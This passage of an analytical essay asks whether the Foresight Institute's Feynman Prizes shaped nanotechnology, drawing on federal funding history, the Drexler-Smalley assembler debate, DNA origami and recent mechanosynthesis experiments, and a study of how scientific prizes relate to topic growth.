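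These were good choices if the purpose was to honour excellent nanoscience. They are poor evidence that the prize steered the field, because IBM, Hewlett-Packard and several leading universities were already backing the research when Foresight honoured it.

The prize kept some of its original interests. The theory prizes of 1999 and 2002 went to work on models of molecular machines. Goddard had used simulation in 1993 to argue that Drexler's designs were mechanically possible if Drexler corrected certain errors. The 2004 awards for protein design also fitted the programme, since Drexler's 1981 paper had proposed designed proteins as the first step towards molecular machines. Although a chemist could reasonably see the prize as drifting towards the mainstream, Drexler could see some mainstream researchers as doing what he had suggested.

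### How the government money arrived

The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the US government's coordinated funding programme, grew out of meetings between civil servants. According to the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), staff from several agencies began meeting in November 1996 to discuss their plans for nanoscale research. They became an official working group in September 1998. The group held workshops, sent experts to visit laboratories around the world, and drafted a plan for a national initiative by August 1999. After the president's science advisers considered the plan, the Clinton administration included it in its budget request for 2001.

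The council's brief history of these steps does not mention Foresight or its prize. Official histories tend to leave out lobbying, so the omission is only weak evidence that Foresight played no part. A stronger point for the sceptic is that the government was taking advice from Williams of HP Labs before Foresight honoured him. He helped edit the working group's 1999 report on research directions, one of the two documents that justified the initiative, and won the Feynman Prize the following year.

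Williams was not an ally of Drexler either. In *Apostolic Succession*, the anthropologist Toumey (2005) quotes him as saying he had spent a huge amount of energy over about 15 years putting distance between himself and Drexler. He had named his group at Hewlett-Packard "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the associations of the word "nanotechnology".

The federal budgets were on a completely different scale from the prize money:

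| Year | Federal nanotechnology funding | Money for the two annual Feynman Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $255 million | $10,000 |
| 2000 | $270 million | $10,000 |
| 2001 | $464 million | $10,000 |
| 2002 | $605 million (estimate) | $10,000 |
| 2003 | $710 million (request) | $10,000 |

By the end of 2001, Foresight had given out about $65,000 in annual and biennial prizes, counting the disputed 1995 award as $10,000. Federal agencies spent that much on nanotechnology about every 75 minutes in 2001. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* puts total federal nanotechnology funding since 2001 at nearly $47 billion, including $1.45 billion requested for 2026.

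A small prize can matter if it changes how others spend much larger sums, but it could not have redirected the initiative by persuading one office, because each agency controlled its own nanotechnology budget and chose projects to suit its own mission. In 2001 the agencies put $144 million into fundamental research and $149 million into "grand challenges", long-term goals in areas such as electronics, energy and medical sensors. Another $78 million went to research centres, $76 million to equipment and facilities, and $17 million to training and the study of social effects.

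Some of this came close to Drexler's language. One grand challenge was to design and make materials correct down to the single atom or molecule, and the White House (2000) had warned that many of the initiative's goals might take 20 years or more. But the planned results were mostly things like better measurements and a terabit memory chip. The plan mentioned nanomachines only as something that fast nanoscale measurements might help scientists design after 2006, and nobody set a target of building an assembler.

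The money also paid for less new research than the figures suggest. Officials told the National Research Council that 25 to 30 per cent of the $140 million increase in 2002 came from agencies reclassifying or moving money they already had. Shinn and Marcovich write that many researchers also hurried to change direction or redescribe their existing work once funding became plentiful, and they suspect that the funding influenced the merger of four Paris laboratories into a nanoscience institute in 2003.

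Seeman recalled submitting a paper to *Nature* about a moving strand in a DNA structure and agreeing to call the strand a "robot arm" in the published version. He found this funny because his interest was in crystallography. Drexler's mechanical vocabulary may have spread further than his research programme.

### The dispute over molecular assemblers

In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist whose use of the word "nanotechnology" had once pleased Foresight, argued in *Scientific American* that a molecular assembler was impossible. This was a serious blow because Smalley had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules, and was a leading campaigner for a national nanotechnology programme. Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with three further letters between the two men and an introduction, *Drexler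 and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

Smalley's original objections were about the tool at the end of the assembler's arm. Even a simple reaction involves several atoms, and Smalley assumed that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each one. He called the first objection the "fat fingers" problem because the fingers, which would themselves be made of atoms, would not all fit around the reaction. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem, in which a finger would tend to bond to the atom it was carrying and make it hard to release in the right place.

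Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, and the bonds within each molecule would hold its atoms in place. Enzymes bring molecules together this way without fingers, and so do ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins.

Smalley used the comparison to argue that an assembler that worked like an enzyme would need water and could not make anything unstable in water. He said that living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium, and asked how a machine with the same limits could make a laser or a computer memory. He also asked Drexler to explain what new chemistry an assembler would use if it did without water. Foresight treated the mention of enzymes as a concession, because Smalley had accepted that they could do precise chemistry. But Smalley later explained that he had led Drexler to the subject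 to show him how limited enzymes were.

In his second letter, Drexler said his proposed factories would contain no enzymes. The machinery would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react. It would then hold them in the best position while their natural vibrations brought them together more than a trillion times a second. Nearby chemical groups, fixed in place, could do some of what water does in a cell. Drexler thought suitable reactions could be as reliable as the switches in a computer.

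Smalley agreed that a robot arm could make two molecules react by pushing them together, but thought they would usually react in the wrong way. The atoms have to move past one another along a particular path, and an arm that can only push and turn a whole molecule has little control over that path. An enzyme controls it better because it surrounds the reacting molecules with a large, carefully shaped group of atoms. Smalley thought very few reactions would work reliably without such help.

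Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that nobody was proposing. Smalley's later objection is much harder to dismiss. Musgrave's hydrogen abstraction tool was a plausible answer for one reaction, but an assembler that could build a wide range of products, including more assemblers, would need a long list of reactions that almost never failed. Drexler referred Smalley to the calculations in *Nanosystems*, but calculations alone were unlikely to convince an experimental chemist.

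The dispute was about money and public opinion as well as chemistry. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an alarming essay in *Wired* about machines that copy themselves. Smalley feared that such warnings would damage public support for nanotechnology, while Drexler thought the dangers were real and made research more urgent. Toumey recounts that Drexler later accused the initiative's leaders of trying to calm public fears by saying that molecular manufacturing was impossible. By 2003, when the prize was ten years old, one of the best-known advocates of nanotechnology in the United States was publicly arguing against the goal the prize was meant to promote.

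### Congress and the 2006 review

Two days after the cover date of the magazine containing the letters, the U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law. It made the federal programme permanent and authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies from 2005 to 2008.

Congress also ordered the National Research Council to study whether "molecular self-assembly" was a feasible way to make materials and devices. Chemists such as Ghadiri were already using self-assembly, and it was not what Drexler and Smalley were arguing about. The website Nanotechnology Now quickly complained that the Act left out any study of molecular manufacturing, and 2012Rocky passed this on to Foresight's readers in *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*.

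Drexler's ideas did influence the Act. In a separate clause, Congress requested a study of responsible development that could cover self-replicating machines, their release into the environment, and defences, but it did not ask whether anyone could build such machines.

The review committee decided to go beyond its instructions. In the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), it quickly concluded that self-assembly could make materials and simple devices, because manufacturers were already using it for both. It thought it more important to assess ways of building complex products from molecules.

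Self-assembly alone works poorly here because it cannot correct mistakes. Suppose each part has a one-in-a-million chance of being misplaced, and a single mistake ruins the product. About 99.9 per cent of products with a thousand parts would work, compared with 37 per cent of those with a million parts and about one in 22,000 of those with ten million. Complex products therefore need extra control, such as restricting how the parts can move or removing faulty pieces before the next stage.

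The committee compared the machines Drexler proposed to very small scanning probe microscopes, or to artificial ribosomes that could assemble many kinds of molecule. To make large objects cheaply, such machines would need to be extremely fast and accurate and waste almost no energy. The committee noted that supporters had offered technical arguments that this was possible, and did not claim to have refuted them. It said that feasibility would depend on how efficient the manufacturing processes could become, and that the long-term vision differed greatly from the popular idea of building computers or houses from molecules at very low cost.

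The expert committee gave molecular manufacturing a fairer hearing than Smalley had, and partly met Drexler's request for an independent review. But thirteen years after the first Feynman Prize in 1993, the committee was still discussing molecular manufacturing as a possibility to assess, while the rest of nanotechnology was receiving more than a billion dollars a year.

The committee also described another path to atomic precision, one that would not require an assembler. Chipmakers had been shrinking the features on their chips for decades, and if the smallest feature kept halving roughly every five years, they would be making features the size of atoms in about 40 years. The committee warned, however, that ordinary silicon transistors would stop working long before then.

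### The microscopes and Feynman's lecture

Government money and new microscopes explain most of the field's growth without the prize. Shinn and Marcovich point out that the money came from several countries, because governments watched each other's research priorities and tried to keep up. Japan had a large programme in the 1990s, before the United States did. Scanning probe microscopes came earlier. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer of IBM applied for a patent on the scanning tunnelling microscope in 1980, Binnig and others invented the atomic force microscope in 1986, and Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer published their xenon-atom lettering in 1990, all before the first Feynman Prize. The microscopes let scientists do new kinds of work at the nanoscale, and the government programmes later paid for many more scientists to do it.

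Toumey chose these three achievements to test the popular claim that Feynman's 1959 lecture launched nanotechnology. He counted citations of the lecture in scientific papers and found only three in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. The annual number did not reach ten until 1992, after all three achievements.

He also asked the scientists themselves. Binnig, Rohrer, Eigler and Calvin Quate, who helped invent the atomic force microscope, all said the lecture had not influenced their work. Rohrer thought he and Binnig might not have heard of it until after they won their Nobel Prize in 1986. Quate said they had simply wanted a better way to examine tiny defects in oxides. Eigler, unlike the others, had read the lecture years before moving any atoms, but he had forgotten this and looked it up again only after his experiment had worked.

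Four other prominent researchers gave similar answers. Three of them, Williams, Mirkin and James Tour (in 2008), won Feynman Prizes. The fourth, the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, thought most people had become excited about nanotechnology for their own reasons and then used Feynman to help justify their interest.

Toumey's longer account, *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (2008), compared Feynman with Gregor Mendel, who first discovered the principles of genetics but did not influence the scientists who rediscovered them decades later. Toumey also warned against treating Feynman like Nostradamus, whose prophecies were so vague that believers could match them to almost any later event.

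It is easy to make the same mistake with the prize and conclude that it caused nanotechnology to flourish, because the field flourished after 1993 and Foresight honoured many of its leading figures. Foresight also contributed to Feynman's posthumous fame. In 1992 it reprinted the lecture in the proceedings of one of its conferences, and the next year it gave the first prize in his name.

The comparison is limited because Toumey asked about Feynman and Drexler, not about whether the prize had affected anybody. Foresight also actively promoted its prize, whereas scientists had long neglected Feynman's lecture. Toumey's findings show how easily people credit an early event with later success, but they do not prove that people did so with the prize.

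### What Drexler's wider campaign achieved

Shinn and Marcovich also provide the best reply to the sceptic. They thought Drexler's efforts were important, though not decisive, in winning public money for nanoscale research, and that he was a central force for part of the 1990s and early 2000s. If they are right, the laureates' indifference to him is weaker evidence than it seems, because a chemist with no interest in Drexler could still have been spending money he had helped to raise.

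Smalley is the clearest example. In his reply to Drexler he wrote that *Engines of Creation*, which he read in 1991, was "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology", and he thanked Foresight for its contributions. He had given copies of Drexler's books to decision-makers at Rice. Smalley and his colleagues discovered fullerenes in 1985, before the book came out, so Toumey goes too far in suggesting that Smalley's interest in Drexler's work led to his Nobel Prize. But that interest may well have helped turn a famous chemist into a campaigner for federal funding.

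Drexler's ideas also influenced at least one protein designer. Carl Pabo told Toumey that Drexler's 1981 paper had been a key motivation for him, and Pabo's 1983 *Nature* article closely followed the paper's suggestions. William DeGrado, another leading protein designer, learned of the paper only after starting his own work.

Politicians may have listened to Drexler more than scientists did. Peterson testified to the House science committee in April 2003, and The New Atlantis (2004) argued that lawmakers who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind and thought they were investing in it. That is hard to reconcile with an Act that funded almost everything except molecular manufacturing. Both could be true if Drexler's vision made politicians enthusiastic and mainstream scientists then advised them on how to spend the money. His campaign would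 then have increased funding for nanotechnology broadly without gaining much for his own programme.

None of this evidence shows that the prize played a distinct role. Pabo and Smalley both read Drexler before the prize existed. His books, Foresight's conferences and Peterson's testimony could all have had the same effects without it.

The prize could still have helped by making the campaign look more respectable. Williams accepted it even though he was hostile to Drexler, and so did Mirkin, who said that Drexler's writings had not influenced him. Having such winners must have helped Foresight. Most of the benefit probably went to Foresight, because scientists at Hewlett-Packard, Harvard and Berkeley hardly needed a $5,000 award to make their own work respectable, though a student like Musgrave had more to gain.

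## What became of the research the first prizes honoured

The subjects of the first two Feynman Prizes developed differently, which suggests that a prize alone does not make a subject grow. Foresight gave the 1993 prize for Musgrave's calculations of how a carbon tool could pull hydrogen off diamond, and the 1995 prize for Seeman's DNA structures. The prizes were similarly small, and hardly anybody worked on either subject at the time. DNA nanotechnology has since become an established field. Mechanosynthesis with carbon tools remained almost entirely theoretical for about thirty years, and most of the laboratory work on it now comes from one company in Ottawa.

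### How DNA nanotechnology grew

Growth was slow at first. Seeman recruited no graduate students in his first seven years at the State University of New York at Albany, where he was a crystallographer in a biology department. In 1988 he moved to the chemistry department at New York University, where his interests were less unusual, and students soon joined him. His worst shortage of labour had therefore ended seven years before Foresight honoured him.

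Later counts are higher than the two dozen or so university laboratories of 2008. The Kavli Prize's *Nadrian C. Seeman*, an undated profile probably from his 2010 award, puts the number at over 50, with hundreds of scientists. The summary of the Science History Institute's *Oral history interview with Nadrian C. Seeman* (2011) gives more than a hundred groups worldwide. These are rough estimates and may not define a group the same way. But if they are roughly right, most of the growth came more than ten years after the 1995 prize, which is a long time for an award to take effect.

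Other causes fit the dates better. In 1994 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used DNA strands to solve a small route-finding problem, which drew people who wanted to compute with molecules into the field. According to the Science History Institute, most members of the international society Seeman later founded for the field were computer scientists, physicists and chemists. A prize from an institute interested in molecular machines may have reached some of them, but Adleman's experiment gave them a problem they already knew how to think about.

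DNA also became much easier to get. Seeman travelled to Leiden to learn how to make it, and a collaborator, Neville Kallenbach, bought the strands for the first fixed junctions. As commercial suppliers improved and prices fell, newcomers could order strands without learning to make them.

Paul Rothemund introduced DNA origami in 2006. He mixed a single strand of virus DNA, about 7,000 bases long, with more than 200 short synthetic strands. Each short strand binds to separate stretches of the long one and pulls them together, so the choice of short strands determines the final shape. Earlier methods often required careful purification and exact proportions, but origami worked with an excess of unpurified short strands, and a laboratory could make a complicated shape in one step. This ease of use and earlier work in DNA computing are two of the most likely causes of origami's growth. They are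 connected, because Rothemund came to the field through DNA computing, and neither depends on the prize.

Seeman's funders had their own reasons for supporting his work, and an official could approve most of it without having any opinion about assemblers. The National Institutes of Health paid for his work on branched DNA, which also occurs in cells when chromosomes exchange genetic material. The National Science Foundation supported a team building DNA machines. He also received money from the US Navy, the US Army, the Department of Energy and, briefly, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA.

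*Popular Science* magazine recognised Seeman before Foresight did, giving him an award for the DNA cube in 1993. The New York section of the American Chemical Society did not give him its Nichols Medal until 2008, nearly 13 years after the Feynman Prize, as the Foresight Institute's *Founder of structural DNA nanotechnology field awarded medal by American Chemical Society* pointed out. The medal also came with $5,000. Foresight's judges deserve credit for recognising an important subject early, but this does not show that the prize made it important.

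*DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) summarises a review that covers uses of DNA origami in biosensing, drug delivery and electronics. The review lists stability, immune reactions and the difficulty of large-scale manufacturing among the obstacles to wider use.

### From calculation to experiment in mechanosynthesis

The first relevant experiments used silicon and other semiconductors and did not involve Musgrave's tool. In the early 2000s a group in Osaka pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope very gently against a surface and pulled out a chosen atom. *Mechanical Atom Manipulation and Artificial Nanostructuring at Low Temperature* (Oyabu, Custance and colleagues, 2006) describes removing atoms this way and putting a single atom into a chosen gap.

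In 2008 a Japanese and European team went further by swapping atoms between the tip and the surface, replacing tin atoms with silicon one at a time to draw a pattern. According to Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS, 2008), the tip and surface briefly form a joint structure when pressed together, and that structure's mechanical properties control the exchange. Robert Freitas called the result "true mechanosynthesis" in the Foresight Institute's *Mechanosynthesis with AFM as a step toward advanced nanotechnology*, because mechanical force alone had made and broken the bonds. Foresight gave its 2009 experimental prize to three of the researchers and its theory prize to Freitas.

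Work on diamond was harder to start. In 2008 the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, £1.53 million over five years to test proposals by Freitas and Merkle. The two had just published a set of tools that could, in theory, build diamond and build and recharge one another. The Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally* traces the project to discussions between Moriarty and Freitas that began in January 2005. The theorists clearly influenced an experimenter, but this seems to have happened through argument and correspondence, as Freitas had not yet won a Feynman Prize.

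When the grant began, Moriarty's group had no experience of low-temperature, high-vacuum force microscopy. By 2015 it had published seventeen papers on force microscopy. That year, Moriarty, Jarvis and colleagues (2015) listed the highlights in *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*, a proposal for further funding. These included flipping a single pair of silicon atoms and imaging organic molecules in fine detail, but no diamond structures. They wrote that only a small number of groups worked on chemistry driven purely by mechanical force, and that nobody had yet built a three-dimensional object atom by atom. They criticised Drexler's wider programme but thought the basic process was sound.

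CBN Nano Technologies, founded in 2017, made a much larger attempt. It is a sister company of the Canadian Bank Note Company, which makes currency and passports. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) announced C$40 million towards CBN Nano Technologies' C$220 million project to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing. The bank note company wanted security features that nobody could forge, and the government wanted skilled jobs.

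For several years the company published very little. Damian Allis, one of its researchers, wrote in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) that patent applications had replaced journal articles. Counting papers would therefore have underestimated the company's work, though it would still have been tiny compared with DNA nanotechnology.

### The hydrogen tool gets a test

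In December 2025 the company reported an experiment very close to the one Musgrave and his colleagues had imagined in 1991. The tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope is a poor chemical tool because researchers seldom know exactly how its atoms are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes a reversed setup, in which tall molecules scattered over a flat silicon sample served as the tips and the flat end of a blunt silicon probe served as the building site. Each molecule could image the site above it and then be used to change it.

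The molecule has a rigid cage on three legs. The same carbon pair as in Musgrave's design sits at the top, capped with an iodine atom. A voltage removes the iodine and exposes the reactive end. The researchers lined this end up with a chosen hydrogen atom on the probe, set the voltage to zero, and brought the two surfaces together in small steps until the hydrogen moved across. They then imaged the site with a different molecule to confirm that the right atom had gone. This worked in 27 of 28 trials, at about 4 degrees above absolute zero.

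The main difference is that the hydrogen was on silicon, which holds it less tightly than diamond does. The team calculated that the transfer releases about 46 kilocalories per mole (2 electronvolts), compared with Musgrave's figure of 37 for isobutane, the stand-in for diamond. The experiment is good evidence that the tool works, though on an easier surface than diamond.

Merkle co-authored both the 1991 proposal and the 2025 test. Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) celebrated the result and noted that the approach behind the tool was many years old.

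The company soon added material as well as removing it. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same molecule to deposit its two carbon atoms on silicon. They removed two neighbouring hydrogen atoms, pressed the tool against the gap, and pulled away. The bond between the carbon pair and the cage broke, and the pair settled across the gap. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and in other experiments added a second pair to the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms.

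On bare silicon the same tool was much less predictable. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts and pulled a silicon atom out of the surface in many of the others. A germanium atom connected the carbon pair to the cage, and the bond between germanium and carbon was about as strong as the new bond between carbon and silicon. The researchers replaced the germanium with carbon, which made the tool's own bond stronger, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon every time.

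| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom from silicon | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the neighbouring pair | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool, at 4 degrees above absolute zero | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
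| The same, at 77 degrees above absolute zero | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

These results are impressive for chemistry on single molecules, but far from the one error in 100 million operations that Drexler's minimal assembler could tolerate. The four carbon steps failed 24 times in 351 attempts, or about once in 15. If the steps are independent, a sequence of all four would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. Even 100 successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of around 3 per cent. The team can inspect the site after each step and sometimes fix a mistake, as Blue and colleagues did when they removed a stray silicon atom, but this makes the work even slower.

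*Mechanosynthesis*, an article from the cryonics publisher Biostasis, argues that the experiments substantially support Drexler against Smalley. Cryonicists hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies, so they have reason to favour this conclusion, but it is partly right. Smalley doubted that an arm could control which way a reaction went, and in these experiments changing the tool's structure did control it. Few reactions are reliable so far, as he expected, and Biostasis lists independent replication among the open questions.

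The prize may have helped. Cowie and colleagues credit three people with raising the money, including the laureates Freitas and Merkle, and winning may have made those two more convincing to a cautious company. Cowie and colleagues also cite the 1996 experiment for which Gimzewski, Schlittler and Joachim won in 1997, and their method of clearing hydrogen is related to work that won Joseph Lyding a later prize. Reilly (2016), in *Foresight Institute honors Prof. Lyding with Feynman Prize*, describes how Lyding used a microscope to draw patterns in the hydrogen on silicon. The laureates' research was useful, but Merkle was working on mechanosynthesis before the prize existed, and the Canadian government's announcement does not mention a prize.

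### Why the two subjects diverged

The simplest explanation is that DNA nanotechnology was much easier. A chemist could mix strands in a test tube and get billions of copies of a structure, using equipment many departments already had. Mechanosynthesis needs an extremely good vacuum, a very cold microscope and custom-made molecules, and it produces one structure at a time. Seeman's work also interested biologists and computer scientists early on, while the carbon tools mattered mostly to people who wanted molecular manufacturing.

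Foresight honoured theoretical work on the carbon tools in 1993, 1998 and 2009, and its founders cared about them more than about almost anything else. If repeated recognition were enough to make a subject grow, mechanosynthesis should have done much better, so the comparison is strong evidence that recognition alone is not enough.

This comparison is only weak evidence against a smaller effect. DNA nanotechnology might have grown a little more slowly without the 1995 award, and mechanosynthesis might have died out altogether without its own. Two subjects that differed in cost, difficulty and usefulness are too few to separate the prize's contribution from everything else. The prize could have mattered more to the subject that stayed small, since a few thousand dollars and a banquet mean more to people with no other audience.

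### Why nobody has claimed the Grand Prize

In October 2004, when the Grand Prize was eight years old, Foresight's president, Scott Mize, told Semiconductor Digest that nobody had come close to winning it. Foresight brought in Peter Diamandis, whose $10 million prize for private spaceflight had just been won, to chair the steering committee. Mize planned to review the rules to encourage more entries and expected to increase the purse. More than twenty years later, the purse is still $250,000, worth roughly half what it was in 1996, and nobody has claimed it.

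The Ottawa experiments placed carbon atoms on silicon, which is remarkable but still far from what the Grand Prize requires. Each tool is a few atoms of the right kind on a molecular stand, and it can be used for only one reaction. A laboratory microscope does all the moving. The Grand Prize requires a complete nanoscale arm with its own moving parts, as well as the adder, and offers no award for partial progress.

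The prize money could not pay for the attempt either. The Canadian project's budget was more than 600 times as large. Anybody capable of building both devices would probably have investors already, and would expect to earn far more from the technology than from Foresight. Feynman's $1,000 also did not cover Tom Newman's research, but the necessary equipment existed and a graduate student could finish the work. A small prize can persuade someone to complete work that is nearly within reach, but it has much less effect when the winner would first have to invent most of the technology.

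The Grand Prize has not been a waste of money, because an unclaimed prize costs its sponsor very little. Its precise description of what Foresight wanted may also have been useful. But it has so far failed to get anybody to build the arm. A larger purse might have attracted more entrants, and smaller prizes for intermediate steps would probably have helped more, since they could have rewarded work that was within reach.

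### The award to Homme Hellinga

The annual prizes reward recent work, which sometimes turns out to be wrong. Foresight gave its 2004 experimental prize to Homme Hellinga, a biochemist at Duke University, for engineering atomically precise devices that could manipulate other molecules.

That description fits two of Hellinga's projects. In 2003 his group reported in *Nature* that it had redesigned natural proteins by computer to bind new targets, including the explosive TNT. In June 2004, days before nominations for the prize closed, the group reported in *Science* that it had turned one such binding protein into a working enzyme. It retracted the enzyme paper in early 2008, after another laboratory found that the activity came from a natural bacterial enzyme contaminating the samples. It also retracted a follow-up paper from 2007, which came too late to influence the award.

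The retracted 2004 paper may have influenced the judges, but it is unlikely to have been the only reason for the prize, because the binding proteins were already well known and fit the citation just as well. In 2009 a group led by Birte Höcker tested five of those proteins and could not detect the binding that the *Nature* paper had reported, so both likely grounds for the award were in serious doubt within five years.

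Waiting five years to make the awards would have avoided the embarrassment over Hellinga, but it would also have made the choice of Baker and Kuhlman, who won the theory prize the same year, much less far-sighted. Their protein design has held up extremely well. A delay also makes it harder to steer research, because by the time a result is secure, many researchers will have already decided whether to build on it. Organisers who want a prize to redirect a field have to accept some mistakes. They can limit the damage by asking an independent laboratory to repeat the central experiment before making the award, though this would cost much more than $10,000.

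### What the losing finalists could reveal

A better test of influence would compare winners with people who nearly won. Foresight published the names of its finalists in 2004, and Semiconductor Digest listed eight people across the two categories. Three won, and the other five were Gautam Dantas, Angela Belcher, William Shih, Freitas and Joachim.

Losing does not seem to have hurt their careers. Shih, who had folded a long DNA strand into an octahedron earlier that year, became one of the leading developers of DNA origami. Freitas began the discussions with Moriarty within about three months and is now a co-author of the Ottawa experiments. Belcher received a MacArthur Fellowship in 2004, an award worth far more than Foresight's. If a career in nanotechnology required a Feynman Prize, at least some of them should have struggled.

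But five people are far too few for a proper comparison, and two of them also won the prize in other years. Joachim had already won in 1997, and Freitas went on to win five years later. All five also got some publicity as finalists, so comparing them with the winners would miss any benefit of being shortlisted. The committee presumably chose the winners because it thought their work was better, so even a large gap in later success might only mean that the judges were right.

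The judges' scores would help with this, if Foresight kept them. Finalists who narrowly lost should be very similar to those who narrowly won, and pooling them over thirty years might give enough cases to detect a fairly large effect. Grant applications would be more direct evidence, especially if applicants cited the prize or reviewers mentioned it. Thesis records could show whether students moved into a subject after Foresight honoured it, which was the aim of the 1993 rules.

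Comparing citations would be the easiest way to start looking for an effect of the prize. Musgrave's paper and Page and Brenner's study of the same problem both came out in 1991, but Brenner did not win a prize until 2002. If citations to the two papers followed similar paths until Musgrave's award in 1993 and then diverged, the award would be a plausible reason. Citations would measure only attention, however, because a chemist can cite a prizewinning paper without changing what they work on.

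## Do prizes change what scientists work on?

Foresight has given too few prizes to measure their influence with much confidence, but there are hundreds of other scientific prizes to learn from. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) covers more than 11,000 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines. Ten years after a topic's first prize, scientists were publishing 40 per cent more papers on it than on similar topics without one. It also had 37 per cent more newcomers and 47 per cent more of the discipline's star scientists.

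Prizes may not have caused this growth, because the same gap would appear if juries were simply good at choosing topics that were about to grow. If prizes caused even half of the growth, a small award might well steer research.

### How the study matched topics

Jin and colleagues collected data on 405 prizes awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. Most prizes go to people, so the researchers had to decide which topics to associate with each winner. They used the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that sorts about 172 million papers into topics by their text. A topic counted as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it, some of them before the award. This gave about four topics per award. The results were similar with thresholds of 5, 15 or 20 papers.

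This rule is rough because the jury may have had only one of the four topics in mind. The ten papers also seem to include work published after the award, so a topic was more likely to qualify if the winner kept working on it. This may slightly exaggerate the topic's later growth.

The researchers then looked for topics that had been developing in the same way but had not won a prize. For each topic, they tracked six things in the award year and each of the ten years before it: papers, citations, citations of the topic's leading researchers, continuing researchers, newcomers, and stars (the most-cited 5 per cent of scientists in the whole discipline). That made 66 numbers per topic. To measure how far apart two topics were, they took the difference between the logarithms of each pair of numbers, squared it, and averaged the 66 results. Logarithms compare proportions, so a gap between 10 and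 20 papers counts the same as one between 1,000 and 2,000.

For each prizewinning topic, they drew up a shortlist of up to 40 close topics in the same discipline. An optimisation program then picked five from each shortlist so that the prizewinning and matched groups as a whole did not differ significantly on any of the 66 numbers. This method found suitable matches for 11,539 of 12,041 topics.

They compared the two groups by a method called difference-in-differences, which removes the growth that would have happened anyway. The researcher measures how much the prizewinning group changed, measures how much the matched group changed over the same period, and subtracts:

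Effect = (prizewinning after − prizewinning before) − (matched after − matched before)

The subtraction matters because the matched topics also grew. If both groups had averaged 100 papers a year in the decade before the award, then by the study's figures the matched topics would have averaged about 184 in the decade after it, and the prizewinning topics about 228. Someone who looked only at the prizewinners would credit the prize with 128 extra papers a year, although the matched topics gained 84 without one. Jin and colleagues worked in logarithms, so they compared the two totals as a ratio, and 228 is 24 per cent more than 184.

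The method assumes that the two groups would have kept growing in parallel without the prize. Matching ensures only that they grew in parallel before the award.

### Growth after the award

The gap opened in the first year after the award and widened for the next ten years. The table gives its size in the tenth year and its average over the decade. The last column comes from the supplement to the preprint, *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2020), and covers a smaller comparison in which every topic had grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

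| Measure | Gap in year ten | Average gap over the decade | Average gap, NIH-funded topics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 40% | 24% | 14% |
| Citations | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| Citations of leading researchers | 25% | 21% | 9% |
| Continuing researchers | 55% | 31% | 19% |
| Newcomers | 37% | 23% | 13% |
| Star scientists | 47% | 29% | 18% |

Almost half of the newcomers were publishing their first paper. These are the people Foresight hoped to reach in 1993. The topics that grew most also drew newcomers from a wider range of disciplines.

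Individual topics varied widely around these averages. When Jin and colleagues compared each prizewinning topic with its matches one at a time, the prizewinner did better on number of papers about 62 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. Many topics grew more slowly after winning a prize than a similar topic that had not won one.

### Did the juries see it coming?

Jin and colleagues describe the link as non-causal and say that a firm conclusion may need better data or a natural experiment. In a placebo test, they treated topics without a prize as winners and matched each with five others. No gap appeared between the supposed winners and their matches, so the matching procedure does not create growth by itself. But no jury had picked these topics, so the test cannot separate a prize's influence from a jury's good judgement.

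Jurors know a lot that a publications database does not record, such as unpublished results and which laboratories are hiring. Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, raise the same problem with the Fields Medal in mathematics, but they think it is less serious there because a committee cannot judge an unfinished proof. It could be very serious in laboratory science. Foresight honoured David Baker about a year after his group published its new protein, and any competent jury would have expected more research on protein design whether or not he won.

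The speed of the change also suggests foresight. A scientist who switches topics after hearing about an award usually needs more than a year to do the research and publish it, so most of the first year's papers must have come from projects already under way. The slow widening over the rest of the decade fits an effect of the prize better, though a topic growing quickly for other reasons would show the same pattern.

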